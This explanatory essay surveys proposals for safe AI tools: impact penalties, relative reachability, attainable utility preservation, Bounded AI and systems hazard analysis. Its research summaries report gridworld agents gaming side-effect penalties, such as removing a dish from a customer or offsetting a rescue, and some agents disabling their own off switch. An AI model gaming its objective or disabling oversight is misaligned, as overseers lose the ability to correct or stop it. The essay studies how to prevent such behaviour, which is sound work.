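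Misuse of biological tools is harder to cover with one type of law. A tool may be small and normally used for medical research, so a law based on scale would not cover it and one based on use might exempt it. But if an inexperienced person needs a general AI agent to operate the tool, a law based on scale could still cover the agent's developer. Legislators could require safeguards in the large model behind the agent and separately control access to the most dangerous small tools.

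## What would make a tool safe

A law that requires safeguards has to define what they should achieve. *Thinking of tool AIs* ends by attempting this for tools. Campolo presents three criteria as necessary for an "idealized safe tool AI", including constrained optimisation and no negative side effects, but allows that the list may be incomplete.

Campolo also suggests that a tool with no negative side effects must already be constrained, because each variable left free during optimisation usually makes side effects more likely. That is a good reason to expect a tool without side effects to be constrained, but it doesn't have to be. If the clinic hired two more doctors and had enough appointments for everyone, the same program would book every patient. The side effect would disappear even though the objective was the same and there was still no rule about complicated patients.

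A separate criterion for constraints is still useful because engineers can check constraints before release, while most side effects appear only after people start using the tool.

No real tool fully meets the criterion on side effects. Campolo concedes that even AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, could be somewhat addictive for people who like winning. Calling one tool safer than another therefore requires measuring side effects and deciding which ones matter. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes a weaker standard, that a tool should have no long-range side effects, such as preserving itself or making copies of itself outside its task. A distracting map app would pass, so this is closer to a standard for avoiding catastrophe.

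### Penalising any large change

One way to avoid listing every possible harm is to penalise all large changes to the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this for very powerful systems. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world and μ is the strength of the penalty. They cap u but not R, so no amount of success can justify an enormous impact. If u can be at most 1 and μ is 100, a plan that succeeds completely with an R of 0.002 scores 0.8. A plan to take over the world with an R of 0.9 scores −89. Drexler's charge for off-task effects has the same form, but it applies only to unwanted effects.

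To calculate R, the AI compares the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on, by predicting how a long list of variables would turn out in each. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. Most of these needn't matter in themselves, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

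R is difficult to define. One proposed definition sets it to the largest change in the probability of any single combination of values. Suppose a billion combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different billion are equally likely with it. No probability has changed by more than one in a billion, so R is tiny, even though the AI has replaced every possible outcome. Adding up all the changes would avoid this particular mistake.

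Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that people want low negative impact, not low impact in general. A designer could start with a very high μ, which makes the AI do nothing, and gradually lower it until the AI does something useful. But the next lower setting might be dangerous. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could influence later research and policy.

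They therefore consider exempting the AI's output, such as a written message, from the penalty. The penalty would still discourage the AI from affecting the world in other ways, but they warn that the message itself could be very dangerous. A tool that only gives advice affects the world almost entirely through its messages, so this exemption would remove most of the protection.

### Counting what is no longer possible

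*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines the problem in simpler agents. In one example, a robot has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase if it took the shortest path. The penalty for side effects should make it go around the vase, but it shouldn't stop a robot cook from breaking eggs for an omelette.

The designer first has to choose a baseline, the situation to compare the result with. The starting situation is a poor choice when things other than the agent are changing. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting situation, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

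A world in which the agent never did anything is a better baseline, but it can create a different problem. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They avoid it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by projecting both options forward to include delayed effects.

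The second choice is how to measure the difference. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

N is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four possible states. While both are whole, all four states are reachable. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and the total penalty rises to 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. A robot with that penalty has no reason to spare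 the second vase once it has broken the first.

Relative reachability only partly solves this problem. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001. A robot that has already broken nine vases has little reason to be careful with the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but this requires finding out what people value.

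### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured impact through goals. The designer gives the system a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before acting, the system estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and compares this with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score it could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and a₀ is doing nothing, then

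score = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

The numerator is the total change in the system's abilities, the denominator adjusts for the scale of the goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numbers for the robot and the vase might look like this.

| Action | Task reward | Best score for keeping the vase whole | Best score for reaching the window | Best score for moving a chair | Change ÷ scale |
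| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10/30 |
| Walk around it | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1/30 |

With λ = 6, walking through the vase scores 10 − 2 = 8 and walking around it scores 9 − 0.2 = 8.8, so the robot walks around. It breaks the vase if λ is below about 3.3 and stays where it is if λ is above 270. The range of good settings is wide only because walking around the vase changes so little else.

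*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that in gridworlds, which are simple games on a small grid of squares, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random. A likely reason is that an action with large, lasting effects changes how well the agent can achieve many different goals, including some of the random ones. In such a setting, the designer doesn't need to know which objects people care about.

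The method also penalises gains in ability, which should discourage an agent from acquiring resources or power. Krakovna and colleagues found some evidence for this in a game where the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was doing nothing throughout, some agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But they note that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change.

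### Results so far

In the restaurant, vase and box-pushing games, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty avoided the bad behaviour when the penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. A simpler measure failed the box test with every baseline, letting the agent push a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it.

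The methods had a lot of help in these tests. For each game, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one with the best true performance, which the designer of a real system usually can't observe. They also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They acknowledge that the exact version of relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

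Turner and colleagues later tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a larger set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects.

Tests on current systems are rare. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers. They report that this constrained a stronger agent they had set up to misbehave. Their penalty depends on what the overseers recognise, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether anyone can measure unforeseen side effects.

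### Four difficult cases

A good medicine should change the world, so a penalty on all change works against it. Suppose a system can make a medicine worth 100, and curing people unavoidably causes 50 units of change. A clean factory costs 12, while a dirty one costs nothing but pollutes a river, which adds 5 units of change. If the penalty is λ per unit of change, the clean factory scores 88 − 50λ, the dirty one scores 100 − 55λ and doing nothing scores 0. When λ is below about 1.8, the system chooses the dirty factory. When λ is higher, it makes no medicine. The clean factory scores higher than the dirty one only when λ is above 2.4, and both then score below 0.

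If the designer exempts the cures from the penalty, the clean factory scores 88 and the dirty one 100 − 5λ, so the clean factory scores higher for any λ above 2.4. Armstrong and Levinstein favour such exemptions because people can usually describe the benefit they want more clearly than all the harms they don't. This seems right for a medicine. But the penalty still depends on the system's own predictions, so it won't prevent side effects of the medicine that the system fails to foresee.

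They also describe a more ingenious exemption, in which two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each acts as though the other were switched off. If the other were off, the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate would have little impact. Both AIs therefore give the correct answer, and the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can move around and discover that the other is on, and few jobs can be divided this way.

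Any measure that treats doing nothing as the safe option can miss harm from inaction. A hospital monitor that stays silent during a patient's heart attack has no impact by these measures. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, the system gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task. At the clinic, leaving out complicated patients counts as a loss if the default is the receptionist's usual timetable, but not if it is an empty one.

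Whether a penalty prevents small effects on many people depends on how it adds them up. In the traffic example with 4,000 drivers, the last driver to join the shortcut saves 5 minutes and delays nearly 4,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, which is less than a second per driver but about 40 minutes in total. A penalty based on the largest delay to any one driver would allow this recommendation, while one based on the total might prevent it. The total is harder to calculate when many separate systems contribute to it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and describe their own solution as a patch.

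The time-limited recommender changes people's beliefs without breaking or moving objects. In principle, a viewer can always change their mind, so the simplest version of relative reachability might record no loss. Attainable utility preservation could record one if an auxiliary goal were "get this person interested in topic B". But the system would need a good model of the person to estimate how much harder that goal had become, and it would learn very little from random goals about clicks or screen positions.

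It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a recommender, which could show a blank screen, a random selection or the newest videos first. Gauthier and colleagues' study of X suggests that the newest-first feed would be a misleading baseline for existing users, because it still shows posts from accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on shifts in users' tastes addresses the harm more directly, but they tested it only on simulated users.

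### Limits on effects instead of effort

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, asks developers to specify where a system will operate (its domain). They must then show that its effects, both inside and outside that domain, will stay within acceptable limits and that people can stop them from escalating. The proposal doesn't require a single measure of impact. A specification for the clinic might look like this.

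| | Limit on effects | How people can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the clinic | No patient waits more than four weeks | The receptionist can change any appointment |
| Outside the clinic | The program can't send messages or alter other records | Staff can disconnect it and book by hand |

The four-week rule covers what happens to patients, unlike the one-minute limit on computing. It would protect complicated patients even if nobody had predicted that the program would leave them out, as long as somebody tracked every patient's waiting time.

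Under the proposal, developers would need stronger limits outside the domain, where they have less control, and more reliable ways to intervene when the limits are uncertain. The proposal applies to the whole system because a language model can do much more when developers connect it to other software, and less when someone monitors it and blocks certain actions. The whole system seems to be the right unit to assess, since a chatbot that passed every test when it could only answer questions needs a new assessment once it can run commands.

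The proposal is mainly about preventing catastrophe, and it assumes people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable. That is plausible for a warehouse robot, but less so for a recommender that gradually narrows people's interests. Stopping the program may also come too late, for example after someone has published a design for a dangerous pathogen. In such a field, people need to be able to contain the output, which is a stricter requirement than an off switch.

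Another difficulty is that useful and dangerous abilities often come together. The proposal lists medical research, psychotherapy and self-driving cars as fields where they are hard to separate. It also argues that separating them might be feasible, partly because the language models of early 2025 could answer advanced science questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. Such accidental gaps can close with the next model, so developers would have to create and test the limits deliberately.

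### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use and manage it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, was probably lost in 1999 without any part breaking, because the sensors in its legs briefly gave a signal that looked like a touchdown when the legs unfolded. The software responded by shutting down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the ground.

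Leveson's method of hazard analysis starts with the losses people want to prevent. Analysts then map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every decision, they ask whether it could be dangerous to make it, not make it, make it at the wrong time, or let its effects stop too soon or last too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

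A pharmacist who checks 200 prescriptions a day may approve a wrong dose, probably because a dangerous prescription comes up only about once in 50 working days, so the pharmacist gets almost no feedback on careless checking. The pharmacy could add one deliberately wrong prescription a day and remove it before anyone prepares the medicine. After 100 working days, it would know how many of the 100 the pharmacist had missed. Waiting for 100 real errors would take 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Real errors may be harder to spot than the test ones, but the pharmacy would have some evidence about whether human approval works.

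The same method would probably have helped Knight Capital, where nobody acted on the emails about the error. Analysts applying it to the recommender would start from a loss such as "viewers' interests become narrower than they would like". They would then see that the company records viewing time but gets no information about this loss, so it needs surveys or some other measure.

Hazard analysis is better suited than a resource limit to finding what a proxy omits, because it starts from losses instead of the program's objective. But the analysts still have to think of the loss, and the company has to accept that it matters. If a clinic doesn't regard longer waits for complicated patients as a loss, its analysis will leave out those waits. The method also gives no overall measure of safety, so two teams may disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

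### What to demand before release

The approaches require quite different evidence, and each gives up some usefulness.

| Approach | Evidence needed before release | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campolo's criterion of no negative side effects | A study of every effect on users and other people | Taken literally, it rules out all software |
| A penalty on impact | A good model of what would happen without the system, and tests of the penalty's strength | The system may avoid large benefits as well as large harms |
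| Bounded AI | Reasons to believe that effects will stay within limits, and a demonstration that people can intervene | Developers can't use it in dangerous fields they don't understand well |
| Hazard analysis | A list of losses, and tests of each safeguard with the people who will use it | Slower release, and safeguards that take up people's time |

Campolo left open whether limiting a system's side effects also limits what it can achieve. The medicine example suggests it often does, at least when the penalty applies to the benefit as well as the harm. Much less is lost when designers can describe the wanted effect separately, or when a harmless alternative is nearly as good, like the path around the vase.

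For everyday tools, hazard analysis seems the most practical. It works with existing software and can cover harms to beliefs or to people who never use the tool. Impact penalties are more relevant to very capable agents, whose plans people may not be able to check one by one. However, the evidence for these penalties still comes mostly from small games.

No approach can rule out rare harm through tests before release. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an AI service seriously injures someone in fewer than one in ten million uses. The regulator would need to see about 30 million uses without a serious injury. A trial in which 10,000 people used the service once a day would take more than eight years to reach that number. After release, a service used a billion times a day would reach it in 43 minutes. If the true rate were one in ten million, about three people would be seriously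 injured in that time.

A company can narrow this gap by releasing a tool to a small group, measuring the losses it identified beforehand and expanding only if they stay low. This works for reversible harm that builds up slowly, such as longer waits or a slower journey. It doesn't work for a tool that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence of failure might be the pandemic itself. Developers of such a tool need limits they can verify before anyone uses it, even if those limits block some valuable research.
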